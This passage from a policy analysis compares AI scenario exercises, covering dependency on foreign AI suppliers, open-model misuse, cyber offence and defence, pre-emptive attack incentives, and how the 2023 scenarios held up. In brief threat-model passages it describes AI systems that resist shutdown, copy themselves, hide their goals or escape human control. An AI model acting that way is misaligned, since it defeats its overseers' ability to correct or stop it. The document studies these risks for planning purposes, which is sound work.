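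*θ*<sub>*j,l*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *C*<sub>*i*→*j*</sub>(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *l*)

Here *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the state that the scenario assigns to factor *i*, and *C* is that state's score for its effect on state *l*. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in a state whose total is the highest or tied for highest.

The scores below are invented, but their directions mostly follow GO-Science's assumptions. A score for one state counts equally against its opposite, and security has no effect on the other two factors.

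| State | Effect on high capability | Effect on wide access | Effect on strong security |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capability | | −2 | −2 |
| Low capability | | +1 | +1 |
| Wide access | −1 | | −2 |
| Narrow access | +1 | | +1 |

High capability with wide access fails the test because high capability gives wide access a total of −2 and narrow access +2, so access would tend to narrow. Only two of the eight combinations pass, both with weak security. The one with high capability and narrow access is much like Take-Off, and the one with low capability and wide access is much like Open Frontier.

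The example can also include intense rivalry between the United States and China. We assume it adds 2 to high capability, because governments spend more, and 3 to wide access, because the trailing side publishes its models. With high capability and wide access together, the total for high capability is −1 + 2 = 1 and the total for wide access is −2 + 3 = 1. Both are positive, so the missing combination now passes, with weak security. It is the only combination that passes while rivalry is intense. It would fail again if the experts thought rivalry added only 1 to wide access.

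This makes the disagreement about the missing scenario much more precise. People who think the scenario is implausible would have to say whether they doubt that a trailing country would publish its models or think that doing so would have too small an effect. With a simple list of forbidden pairs, they could reject it without giving a reason.

The method takes a lot of work. Six factors with five states each would need 750 scores. Ross and Ross used 15 factors with three states each, which needs 1,890 scores and allows more than 14 million combinations. To save time, they had a single language model play five experts who argued with one another and recorded their reasons. This leaves a full transcript, but one model playing all five can't show how much real experts disagree.

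Ross and Ross also change the scores at random and count how often a scenario remains consistent, to see whether it depends on one doubtful number. They warn that a consistent set of scores doesn't guarantee a coherent story. Because the method looks for stable combinations, it handles sudden changes badly. This is a serious limitation for AI, where a single government order or stolen model could change who has access within days.

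### Choosing scenarios for their usefulness

Consistency checks usually leave too many scenarios, so teams also choose among them for usefulness. In 2023 GO-Science left out any largely benign scenario. It wanted to challenge policymakers, and most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios excluded by design.

This choice produced a misleading pattern. Both 2023 scenarios with wide access scored 1 or 2 for safety, while all three with narrow access scored 4 or 5. The team included no scenario with open, safe AI and none with closed, dangerous AI. An official who used the scenarios to test a ban on open-weight models would probably have concluded that the ban made AI safer, but much of that result would have come from the team's choice of scenarios.

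The 2026 set is better in this respect. Take-Off combines narrow access with the lowest possible security score, so restricting access no longer looks like a guarantee of safety. GO-Science also added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It scores 5 for both security and cooperation, but only 3 for access. Only Open Frontier has wider access, and its security is poor. A department that wants to promote open models still has no scenario in which they are both widespread and reasonably safe.

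The Centre for Future Generations acknowledged making a similar choice. It excluded futures in which strong open models do little harm. Its reason was that policymakers have more need to prepare for misuse, not that it thought such futures unlikely. One of the finished endings, A Bright Winter, partly makes up for this omission. In it, open-source models keep AI cheap and widely available, cybercrime rises, and large organisations defend themselves successfully.

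Dangerous futures are the right ones for designing defences, but a government also needs benign futures to see what benefits its precautions might sacrifice. Suppose a ban on open models would prevent 8 points of harm in a future with widespread misuse, but lose 5 points of benefit in a future without that misuse. If the scenarios include only the first future, the ban appears to have no downside. Adding the second lets ministers see that they might lose those benefits, and that they need some idea of how likely the misuse is before they decide.

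## Security when few hold advanced AI and when many do

A country with no frontier developer faces different dangers depending on how many others have advanced AI. If one or two states control it, they can raise the price, attach conditions or cut off the supply. If almost anyone can download it, no supplier can take it away, but criminals can get it too. The exercises are broadly consistent on this contrast between dependency and misuse. Their accounts of how either danger would develop are less convincing, because each includes at least one doubtful step.

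### Eight futures after AGI

Pavel and colleagues organise their scenarios around a similar contrast. Their first dimension is how centralised AGI development is, ranging from one actor or a small coalition to many actors. The second is the geopolitical result. AGI may strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or something may halt development before anyone reaches AGI.

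| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| AGI strengthens the United States | 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | 5. The New '90s |
| AGI strengthens US adversaries | 2. Cold War 2 | 6. Authoritarian Advantage (China dominates) |
| AGI weakens both | 3. The Wild Frontier | 7. The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | 4. The Corked Bottle | 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

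Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of the result. Their table can't show this, because all four results appear in both columns. The table is more useful for working out what else each result would require. The first scenario and Cold War 2, for example, differ mainly in whether countries succeed in denying resources to their rivals. In the first scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States still gains, because it and its allies adopt AGI quickly and together deny their rivals the chips and data needed for the best systems. In Cold War 2, the United States and China each try to deny the other resources, but both fail and they end up with roughly equal AGI.

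The United States alone can't make denial work because it doesn't control the whole chip supply chain. Pavel and colleagues also admit that a technical lead might bring little advantage if a country that follows quickly gets the same benefits.

The table could mislead readers outside the United States. It counts a draw as a gain for America's adversaries because America starts ahead. "Several actors" can also mean two superpowers, which would look like concentration to a reader in The Hague. Cold War 2 is therefore a poor guide to a world in which criminals can run the best models. The Wild Frontier is probably better, since Pavel and colleagues warn that decentralised development could destabilise the world by making non-state groups much more powerful.

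### Dependency on a few suppliers

In GO-Science's Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the AI that most people use. British firms adopt it because it is cheap and their competitors use it. Like many other countries, Britain comes to rely on foreign AI for productivity and defence. Some countries' access to the best systems depends partly on their political alignment, which limits the policies they can choose. Britain also has little bargaining power because it runs a persistent trade deficit in digital services.

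It is doubtful that dependence would lead to obedience, because a threat to cut off a customer is only as strong as the loss the customer would suffer. In this scenario, open-weight models are about 18 months behind the best systems, which complete tasks that take a person a month or longer. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, the open models could manage tasks that take a person nearly four working days. A British ministry that had prepared to run an open model would lose a good deal if it were cut off, but it could keep working. An unprepared ministry would have no AI until it had found machines and trained staff.

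The supplier would also lose revenue, and its other customers would start looking for alternatives. Competition between the two companies might protect Britain from a price rise, but not from an American government order that applied to both.

In Take-Off, the US government gives its closest allies, including Britain, limited access to new AI systems months after it gets them itself. The delay matters more because AI is improving so fast and China is close behind. If China were three months behind the United States and Britain received American systems four months late, British defenders would have weaker AI than Chinese attackers. GO-Science adds that the United States could later stop sharing its best systems with allies altogether.

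Take-Off also assumes that even a small lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless" against cyberattack. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because a superior AI can find more flaws in a network but still has to reach it, and armed forces can isolate their most important systems or keep older ones in reserve.

### Coercion by withdrawal

Clingendael's third narrative, in which only the United States and China have highly advanced AI, describes coercion more directly. President Trump tells the EU to choose between American and Chinese technology. To keep access to American AI, the EU must drop most of its ethical rules for AI and buy much less from China, and it gives in. When European politicians later propose special taxes on AI to offset the outflow of money, Trump threatens to take the United States out of NATO.

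The second threat doesn't depend on AI. Europe already relied on the United States for defence, so the narrative doesn't make clear how much extra power AI gives Washington. A country can also lose access to advanced AI without anyone trying to coerce it. The real American restrictions of June 2026 followed security concerns, not a demand for European concessions.

In a more detailed case from the same narrative, Russia has come to depend on Chinese AI and robots. Chinese companies then issue "security updates" that give Beijing control over Russia's automated industries. When several regions resist, parts of their power grids and logistics networks stop working. Robots ignore Russian commands and wait for instructions from Beijing until the local authorities comply.

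Owning the robots didn't protect the Russians, and having a copy of the model's weights wouldn't have either, as long as the robots accepted remote updates. A country that wants to be independent therefore also needs to control the updates. It is less clear why Russia would install updates it couldn't inspect. Its security services would surely see the danger, but they might have no choice once the country's factories needed Chinese software to run.

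### Unchecked power

Hyperpower, the Cass-Beggs and da Mota scenario with a single controllable superintelligence, is the extreme case of concentration. In it, one government or company reaches superintelligence first, uses its AI to build still better AI, and sabotages competitors to keep its lead. A small group inside that government or company might then take control and impose its values permanently.

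Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves doubt the first assumption in this argument, that people could control a superintelligence by 2030. If control fails, the result is their fourth scenario, Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence), in which one or more systems pursue their own goals. The number of systems hardly matters in that scenario, because people are unlikely to regain control even if rogue systems fight each other.

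The claim that a superintelligence would give its owner near-total power over everyone else is also an assumption. In Hypercompetition, the scenario with several superintelligences, no developer attacks the others early on, partly because none is sure it could survive a counterattack. The owner of a single superintelligence would have similar reason to hesitate before attacking a state with nuclear weapons.

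A small group could be dangerous without dominating the world. A president or chief executive who controlled both the most powerful AI and the army could overcome domestic opposition long before they could defeat a foreign rival. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that constitutional checks would be enough to prevent this. They suggest placing the most powerful AI under an international organisation whose members include rival military powers, so that each could retaliate if another tried to seize it. This would be difficult because the leading state would have to give up sole control when it had the most to gain from keeping it.

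The New '90s also starts with the United States as the only leader, but Pavel and colleagues classify it by how it benefits American power. The name refers to the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when no other state could match the United States. This future could benefit the United States and still leave the Netherlands as dependent as it is in Clingendael's third narrative.

### Misuse when many hold advanced AI

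In Clingendael's Port of Rotterdam narrative, open-source AI has become the norm, although progress has been slower than some people hoped. A swarm of drones carrying explosives attacks the port and hits five container ships. An AI navigation system keeps changing the drones' route to avoid jamming. The police don't know who sent the drones.

Such an attack depends mostly on drones, explosives and a navigation system, which may be quite specialised, rather than on a frontier model. Restricting the weights of the largest general-purpose models might therefore do little to prevent it. Clingendael's proposals mainly target the drones. It wants the EU to license and register advanced drones and require geofencing, which uses satellite positioning to keep a drone out of forbidden areas. Geofencing would stop careless owners and some criminals, but a capable group could build drones without it.

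The response to an attack can do further damage. In the narrative, a Danish politician is pleased by the news from Rotterdam because it will help him pass a law on mass surveillance with AI cameras. Fake videos are also disrupting the 2029 European elections. Although Europe has all the open models it wants, it depends on Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, to identify the fakes. Meta can still identify some of them but helps only when it chooses to.

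Cass-Beggs and da Mota reach a similar conclusion about misuse in their AI Stall scenario, where AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026. Almost everyone with a phone can use it, and malicious users have caused serious physical and economic harm. This suggests that a halt in AI progress wouldn't be enough to make current systems safe.

### Cyber offence and defence

GO-Science's two slow-progress scenarios help show whether wide access favours attackers, because AI has almost the same abilities in both. In Slow Burn, where access is moderate, defenders generally keep pace with attackers. They use AI to find and fix flaws, and new software has far fewer of them. In Open Frontier, where access is widest, attackers generally stay ahead. States and criminal groups can automate cyber campaigns lasting weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and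 resist shutdown.

GO-Science attributes the difference partly to open models being hard to monitor and safeguard. It also mentions cuts in safety research, but these occur in both scenarios. Worse relations between states probably contribute, since Open Frontier includes a conflict in East Asia and frequent state cyberattacks.

Defenders can download open models too, so wide access doesn't by itself favour attackers. The outcome depends heavily on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose a hospital and an attacker have the same AI tools, which reveal the same 20 serious flaws in the hospital's software to both, and any one flaw is enough to break in. If each flaw independently has a 10 per cent chance of still being open when the attacker tries it, the attacker has an 88 per cent chance of getting in. If faster repairs cut the chance for each flaw to 1 per cent, the attacker's chance falls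 to 18 per cent.

The exercises disagree on whether attackers or defenders would win. In AI Stall, attackers gain because defenders have been slow to adopt new tools. In the RAND scenario where a coalition of democracies leads, wide deployment of AGI helps society resist cyberattacks more cheaply and effectively. Each team chose a balance between offence and defence to fit its story, so a government can't use the scenarios to predict which balance to expect. It can still influence the balance by getting hospitals and ports to make repairs faster.

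### Influence through open models

In the Open Frontier scenario, Europe and other middle powers become less dependent on the United States because they can choose among American, European and Chinese suppliers. But Chinese systems become the default in most other regions. China sets the standards there in practice and uses other countries' dependence on its technology to gain influence. Western rules have little effect on the leading Chinese models.

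GO-Science says little about how a supplier gains power over a country that already has a model's weights. If China stopped publishing models, a user in Nairobi who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep running it. China's influence would have to come from something the user still needed, such as the next model, chips, cloud services or technical support. That influence would therefore usually take effect more slowly than cutting off a closed service.

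A hidden flaw in an AI tool could cause harm faster. Clingendael imagines organisations unknowingly adopting "Trojan Horse" AI tools that expose their systems to spying and attack. Open weights let outsiders test a model as much as they like, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. A Dutch agency that ran a Chinese model on an isolated network would be at less risk than one that connected it to the internet and let it act on its own.

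### What middle powers gain

The Port of Rotterdam narrative also includes benefits, as Dutch companies use open models to extend their lead in agricultural and health technology and poorer countries catch up in knowledge. In the AI Stall scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect cheap autonomous weapons to give lesser powers a chance to improve their position, but in their narrative version of it, such weapons still generally favour the richest and most technologically advanced states. Both could be true if a small state became harder to invade but still could not threaten a large one.

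In the Precarious Precipice scenario, AI has advanced greatly but hasn't reached human level at everything. Most states and even large companies have their own advanced models, but models alone don't make them independent, and some still fall far behind because they lack chips, energy, money or skilled people. A state that adopts AI too slowly loses wealth and military strength, but if it adopts AI too widely, failures may spread between automated systems or people may no longer make the important decisions. No state can safely slow down while its competitors keep going.

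Middle powers may gain in a different way in Cold War 2, where the United States and China compete to sell their AI to everyone else. A country with two eager suppliers can ask for better terms than it could with one. But Pavel and colleagues also describe both superpowers trying to lock customers in, and a country whose hospitals and tax offices depend on one supplier's system loses most of that bargaining power.

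### Comparing the two dangers

Clingendael rates the effect of each of its narratives on six Dutch security interests, which allows a rough comparison.

| Narrative | Access and progress | Interests with a high impact | Interests with a medium impact | Interests with a low impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Rotterdam | Wide access, slower progress | None | Territory, people's safety, the economy, the environment, social and political stability | International legal order |
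| Fragile power balance | Wide access, disruptive AI | The environment, social and political stability, international legal order | Territory, people's safety, the economy | None |
| European dependency | Limited access, disruptive AI | All six | None | None |

The third narrative, dependency, looks worse for every interest than the first, open-source misuse, but the two also differ in how disruptive AI is. The second and third are easier to compare because AI is disruptive in both. Limited access makes three of the six ratings worse, and the other three are already as high as the scale allows. The ratings therefore favour wide access if AI is disruptive. It's unclear whether this holds when progress is slower, because Clingendael didn't develop a scenario with slow progress and limited access.

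Clingendael rates the Port of Rotterdam narrative's impact on the international legal order as low. That looks too low, because the narrative describes autonomous weapons spreading while states ignore the rules or can't agree on them. Raising the rating to medium wouldn't change the comparison.

The choice between dependency and misuse is also less stark for the Netherlands than in these narratives. A Dutch criminal can download a Chinese model whether or not a Dutch ministry uses it, so a ministry that runs the model as a fallback reduces its dependency and adds almost nothing to misuse. The trade-off is much sharper for the United States and China, whose companies decide whether to publish the weights of the best models.

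### Rivals with similar AI

A few rivals may hold advanced AI, rather than one holder or many. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe two versions of this scenario, which they call Hypercompetition. In the first, five companies control superintelligences of similar ability, two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. The companies are strong enough to influence or control their governments, and may use national armed forces against each other. In the second, the American and Chinese governments have one superintelligence each. This could lead to a stable standoff, particularly if each side's AI convinces its government that peace is in both sides' interests. The most dangerous period comes before that, while neither side is sure how strong the other is.

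Pruet and colleagues examine whether a state that is behind in AI would attack before the leader's AI became overwhelming. At one extreme they consider, AI's benefits rise gradually as the leader spends more on computing and research. At the other, the benefits rise abruptly at some point, so a small lead could become decisive. They also describe a "spiky" case in between, where AI has extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas, such as cyberattack.

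Military planning shows how an abrupt rise might happen. Some plans contain traps, which are moves that look good until someone plans far enough ahead to see their consequences. A trap that becomes visible only at the eighth step will catch an AI that plans seven steps ahead but not one that plans eight. A modest increase in computing could therefore let one side set many traps that the other can't see.

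Clingendael's second narrative, about a fragile balance of power, describes a surprise that a planner watching only the leading American and Chinese models would miss. The United Arab Emirates, which doesn't lead in AI, unveils a cheap AI-enhanced weapon that disables incoming missiles. China adapts it within weeks and passes it to Russia, and Ukraine's drones and missiles suddenly become useless.

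### When the trailing state gains by attacking first

Pruet and colleagues make the argument about pre-emption in words, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate its logic. Points are measured from the trailing state's present position, which is zero. If the trailing state attacks the leader's data centres, it loses 40 points through retaliation and has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the leader's advance. If the advance continues, the trailing state loses 10 points when benefits rise gently and 80 when they rise abruptly.

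| Trailing state's choice | Leader races, gentle benefits | Leader races, abrupt benefits | Leader keeps an agreement on parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −10 | −80 | 0 |
| Attack | −44 | −72 | −40 |

If benefits rise abruptly, an attack costs 40 points plus a 40 per cent chance of losing 80 anyway, which makes 72. This is a terrible result, but it is 8 points better than waiting. If benefits rise gently, attacking is much worse than waiting. More generally, the trailing state gains by attacking first when:

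*s* × *D* > *c*

Here *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *D* is the damage the leader's advance would do to the trailing state, and *c* is what the attacker would lose by attacking. With these numbers, *D* has to be above about 67.

The trailing state won't know in advance which case it is in. If *p* is its estimate of the chance that benefits will be abrupt, its expected loss from waiting is 10 + 70*p*, so it attacks only if *p* is above 81 per cent. Secret sabotage may be more tempting. If sabotage meant losing only 10 points and had a 30 per cent chance of success, it would be worthwhile at any *p* above 33 per cent. The leading state should therefore expect attempts to sabotage its computers long before it expects a missile attack.

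The leader can avoid an attack by agreeing to parity. Suppose it would gain 80 points from an abrupt and unopposed advance, lose 40 in a war, and gain 10 from an agreement. Racing would provoke an attack, and the leader's expected result would be 0.4 × 80 − 40, or −8, so an agreement would be better. But the trailing state has to believe the leader is keeping its word. It would still attack if it put the chance of secret cheating above 83 per cent, and it would try sabotage, which would hurt it less than war, at anything above 42 per cent. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make important discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can barely observe. If it does, inspections would have to be much more intrusive to reassure anyone.

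The argument is based on the assumption that the trailing state will never catch up. Open-weight developers have recently followed the leaders within months, and a state that expected to do the same would lose less by waiting, unless the leader could exploit its advantage before the others caught up. The example also leaves out the possibility that the leader could recover from a successful attack. If it could rebuild in a year, the attacker would gain much less while suffering the same retaliation.

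### Replies to the pre-emption argument

Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between rivals more stable. Her paper, "Racing Toward Clarity", appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND. The title suggests a possible reason, which is that a faster race would reduce uncertainty sooner. In the example, the trailing state acts on its estimate of *p*, so learning early that benefits rise gently would remove its reason to attack. But it might learn the opposite, and a faster race would leave less time to negotiate an agreement.

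Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared risks such as misuse and misaligned AI to a game-theory model of the race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Suppose racing adds 30 points of expected harm for each side. If benefits rise gently, a leader that would have gained 10 points by racing now loses 20, so it prefers an agreement even without a threat of attack. If benefits rise abruptly, the trailing state's loss from waiting grows from 80 points to 110. Shared risks therefore give both sides more reason to agree, but they also make an attack more attractive to the trailing state if talks fail.

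People's beliefs about the two cases seem to affect what they recommend. RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Advice given in an exercise may differ from decisions made in a real crisis, but this suggests that a government could take dangerous steps because its advisers believed the benefits would be abrupt, whether or not they were right.

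### What recurs in both kinds of future

The dangers of misuse and dependence both persist, whichever one dominates. In Transformation Economy, open-weight models 18 months behind the frontier still give attackers considerable help. In Open Frontier, countries that no longer depend on American models still need chips, and many depend on China. In all three of Clingendael's narratives, people also lose track of what is true. Wide access lets anyone flood the internet with fakes, and when only two countries have the best AI, their systems determine what Europeans see.

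Loss of control also occurs both when many hold advanced AI and when few do. In Open Frontier, rogue systems copy themselves and resist shutdown, while in Take-Off the leading American system hides its goals. With fewer developers, it might be easier to agree on precautions, but fewer outsiders can notice that something is wrong.

GO-Science lists several themes that recur in most or all of its scenarios. One is that a few companies continue to dominate the frontier, while many less advanced abilities become cheap and widely available. Another is that countries outside the frontier do well or badly depending on their access to technology, their partnerships and how well they cope with a divided world. The first doesn't fit the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so a department shouldn't assume it when testing a policy.

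### Policies that work in both

GO-Science recommends no specific policies but advises departments to look for actions that help in more than one scenario. The recommendations made by Clingendael and by Cass-Beggs and da Mota can be tested this way.

| Policy | If few hold advanced AI | If many hold it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks on software updates for robots and vehicles | A foreign supplier can't quietly take control | Hackers can't spread a corrupted update | Checks delay urgent repairs |
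| Stronger cyber defence | A stronger state can do less damage | Criminals can do less damage | It may fail against far superior AI |
| Domestic computing capacity | The country has a fallback | More organisations can run open models | It still needs imported chips |
| Research on controlling AI | The dominant system is less likely to escape control | Fewer systems go rogue | It can't stop deliberate misuse |
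| Limits on automated decisions, for example on nuclear launch | A hidden fault does less harm | Failures spread less easily | Rivals without limits may act faster |

The case for checking updates is particularly strong because the same inspection protects against both hostile suppliers and ordinary criminals. But if an auditor took two weeks to approve each update, attackers would have two more weeks to exploit a known flaw. To limit this delay, regulators could approve small security fixes quickly and reserve the full inspection for updates that change who can control a machine.

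Clingendael instead puts sustained investment in strategic industries first, calling it "the best possible defence across all Plausible Tomorrows". This fits its third narrative best, since a country that makes something others need is harder to threaten. ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips, is an example. But in that narrative ASML is about to leave the Netherlands, and Europe notices its weakness too late to act. Investment also does little to stop drones from reaching Rotterdam. It may be a good policy, but it would have to start early and wouldn't replace direct protection for ports and hospitals.

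In the most ambitious proposal, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process judges the risk tolerable. If this worked, it would remove the dangers of Hyperpower, Hypercompetition and Rogue ASI. The United States and China would both have to take part and trust each other not to cheat. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that other governments start building the foundations of an agreement now, so that the leading powers could join later. They also want rivals to consider rules for limited, predictable sabotage and retaliation, which might keep a secret attack on a data centre from turning into a war.

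Restricting open-weight models fails the test of working in both kinds of future. It could reduce misuse, but it would also leave the Dutch ministry with a weaker fallback and its American supplier with more power. Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose restricting only systems that could significantly help attackers cause catastrophic harm. That would weaken the ministry's fallback less if developers could separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. In cybersecurity they may not be able to, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair the system or break into it.

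## How well the scenarios hold up

GO-Science never claimed that any of its scenarios would happen, so events can't prove one of them wrong. A set of scenarios can still be of little use, however. We can judge its usefulness by whether events stayed within the range it covered, whether it highlighted the factors that later changed, whether officials made different decisions because of it, and whether the people who used it got better at judging the future.

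A team can pass the first check too easily by writing scenarios that cover a very wide range. If AI progress stops in one scenario and machines take over the world in another, almost anything that happens will fall between them. Comparing events with each scenario individually is more revealing, because officials test their plans against particular combinations of outcomes.

### The 2023 scenarios three years on

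About half the period covered by GO-Science's first set of scenarios has now passed. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, published in October 2023, contains short versions of the five scenarios and plainer statements about who would build and use AI.

| Statement in 2023 | Position in late 2026 | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| In the near future, a few companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta would build frontier models | A few companies still lead, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China are close behind | Right about the small number, but the list had no Chinese company |
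| A few more would probably enter within 18 months, perhaps including Amazon and Apple | xAI and DeepSeek were the newcomers that reached the top | Right about new entrants, wrong about which ones |
| Most of the experts consulted thought open-source models would not catch up with the leaders | The best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December | Right so far, by a small margin |
| Methods that needed much less compute could change the market | DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025, and China now leads in open-weight models | Right |
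| By one estimate, demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026, which could hold back progress | Progress on software tasks has sped up | No sign of the slowdown |
| In one scenario, open-source developers create capable autonomous agents in the late 2020s | Developers of closed models were already selling such agents by 2026 | Right about agents, wrong about who and when |
| In another, authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models | Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models | Largely right |
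| In a third, a company sells access to the best system but keeps its weights secret | Leading developers do this, but the US government has also made one of them suspend access | Right about companies, but missed the part a government would play |

The plain statements have held up better than the scenarios, partly because of how GO-Science defined its access axis. In 2023 the axis ran from control by large technology companies to widespread open-source AI. Both ends apply in late 2026, since a few companies lead and anyone can download a model about three months behind theirs. A score of 3 wouldn't describe this well, because it suggests a moderate amount of each.

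In the full report on the 2023 scenarios, GO-Science expected a few large companies to dominate for several years and said separately that highly capable open-source systems could also emerge. The single axis made it hard to include both in the same scenario.

The 2023 paper also did fairly well at identifying what would change. It named compute, more efficient training and the release of open models, all of which mattered. Its section on access doesn't mention distillation, which became the subject of a diplomatic dispute, and none of the five scenarios includes a government cutting foreigners off from a model they already use. The paper lists limits on trade in AI hardware as a factor, but no similar limits for models.

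This second gap comes partly from the method. The scenarios leave out new government interventions, which makes sense for British policy. But a British official can't choose American policy, so the method should have allowed the scenarios to include an American order as an outside event.

AI is already more capable than in the least ambitious scenario, AI Disappoints, which is set in 2030. In that scenario, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks and needs close supervision, whereas by February 2026 the best model could complete some software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The scenario's account of business use looks more accurate. Many of its companies lack the skills and well-organised data to benefit from AI, and in 2026 only about a quarter of British firms used it. None of the 2023 scenarios quite combines AI this capable with business use this low, although use could still catch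 up by 2030.

In an annex to the 2026 edition, GO-Science matches its old scenarios with the new ones and explains the main changes in their scores. It doesn't judge which old scenario has been closest to actual events.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Change in score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 | Open-weight models would still be fairly accessible, and this is the lowest plausible use by 2030 |
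| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 | The scenario now represents a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 | Widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 | Misaligned AI and an AI race are now central themes |

The change to Wild West is the clearest sign that AI moved faster than the scenarios had allowed for. The original version described its level of progress as a continuation of the trend, but three years later GO-Science called that same level a slowdown. The higher adoption score for Transformation Economy instead corrects an inconsistency in the old scenario, which had widespread job losses without enough firms using AI to cause them.

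### Whether anyone decided differently

GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used the first set of scenarios and still ask for it regularly. This shows that officials find it helpful, but it doesn't show that it changed any of their decisions.

Research on scenario planning in general has the same weakness. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes the literature as full of apparent success stories, calls these extremely weak evidence, and recommends studying failures. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, mention a study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but point out that successful firms may be more likely to do scenario planning.

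Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a scenario was useful. If a scenario about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals led ministers to pay for better defences, and the attacks then failed, a later reviewer would judge the scenario inaccurate even though it had helped. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) argues that long-term energy scenarios, accurate or not, affect what governments and investors do. It adds that widely differing scenarios can hinder planning and stall development. The same could happen with AI if a minister shown five very different futures took them as a reason to put off every decision.

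### Experiments on confidence and judgement

Researchers can measure effects on judgement more directly by questioning people before and after they use scenarios. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported four such experiments, two on confidence and two on whether people's beliefs were consistent. In the confidence experiments, business students estimated figures such as a profit margin or market share and gave a range around each estimate. Their ranges were wider after they had used scenarios, so they had become less confident. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People tend to find detailed stories too believable, and this can make them take seriously futures they would otherwise have dismissed out of overconfidence.

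Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They asked psychology students to forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that had read none. Schoemaker's experiments had no control group, and his students knew more about what they were forecasting, so either difference might explain the conflicting results.

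Phadnis and colleagues tested experts on real decisions about American ports, roads and railways. Before each workshop, the experts said which investments an agency should make over the next 30 years and how sure they were. Each then spent the morning on one scenario, discussing it in a group and dividing 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be. In the afternoon everyone saw the results for all the scenarios and answered the original questions again.

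| Host | Answers compared | Result after several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 343 | 55% of answers changed, but overall confidence stayed about the same |
| Ocean port | 285 | 69% changed, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency | 351 | Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% |

Many experts changed their minds, but the group's overall confidence did not change. The change in the third workshop matters most for AI policy, because experts who had seen several futures were more willing to keep their options open. A ministry that reacted the same way might sign a shorter contract with its American AI supplier. Even so, half the experts' answers favoured the least flexible option.

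Working with just one scenario made experts more favourable to investments that were useful in it. At the port, when they changed their minds about such an investment, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent across all investments. If a department holds a workshop on Take-Off alone, participants will therefore probably leave keener on policies that suit Take-Off, however unlikely that future is. Experts were less likely to change answers they had been certain about. They changed 37 per cent of those, compared with 71 per cent of all answers.

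These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. Some experts might have changed their answers just because they were asked twice. The table also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 351 answers at the federal agency came from 27 people who each answered 13 questions, and answers from the same person tend to be similar.

Experiments with students and simulations also give scenario planning some support. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning made them less swayed by how a problem was worded and improved their decisions more than traditional planning tools did, though the students rated the quality of their decisions themselves. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a laboratory game that players could win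 only by changing strategy, and found that analysing several scenarios helped them abandon an approach that had stopped working.

### Effects on accuracy

Imagining more futures can make people worse at forecasting. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* describes an exercise in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to think through many ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent, because each outcome had become easier to picture. The experts had also raised their probabilities for things that never happened. Open-minded specialists in the subject made the biggest errors, while more dogmatic experts dismissed the odder stories and did better.

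A planner could bring the total back to 100 per cent by dividing every probability by 1.58, which would lower a 40 per cent estimate to about 25 per cent. This wouldn't correct the estimates if the most vivid scenario's probability had been inflated more than the others.

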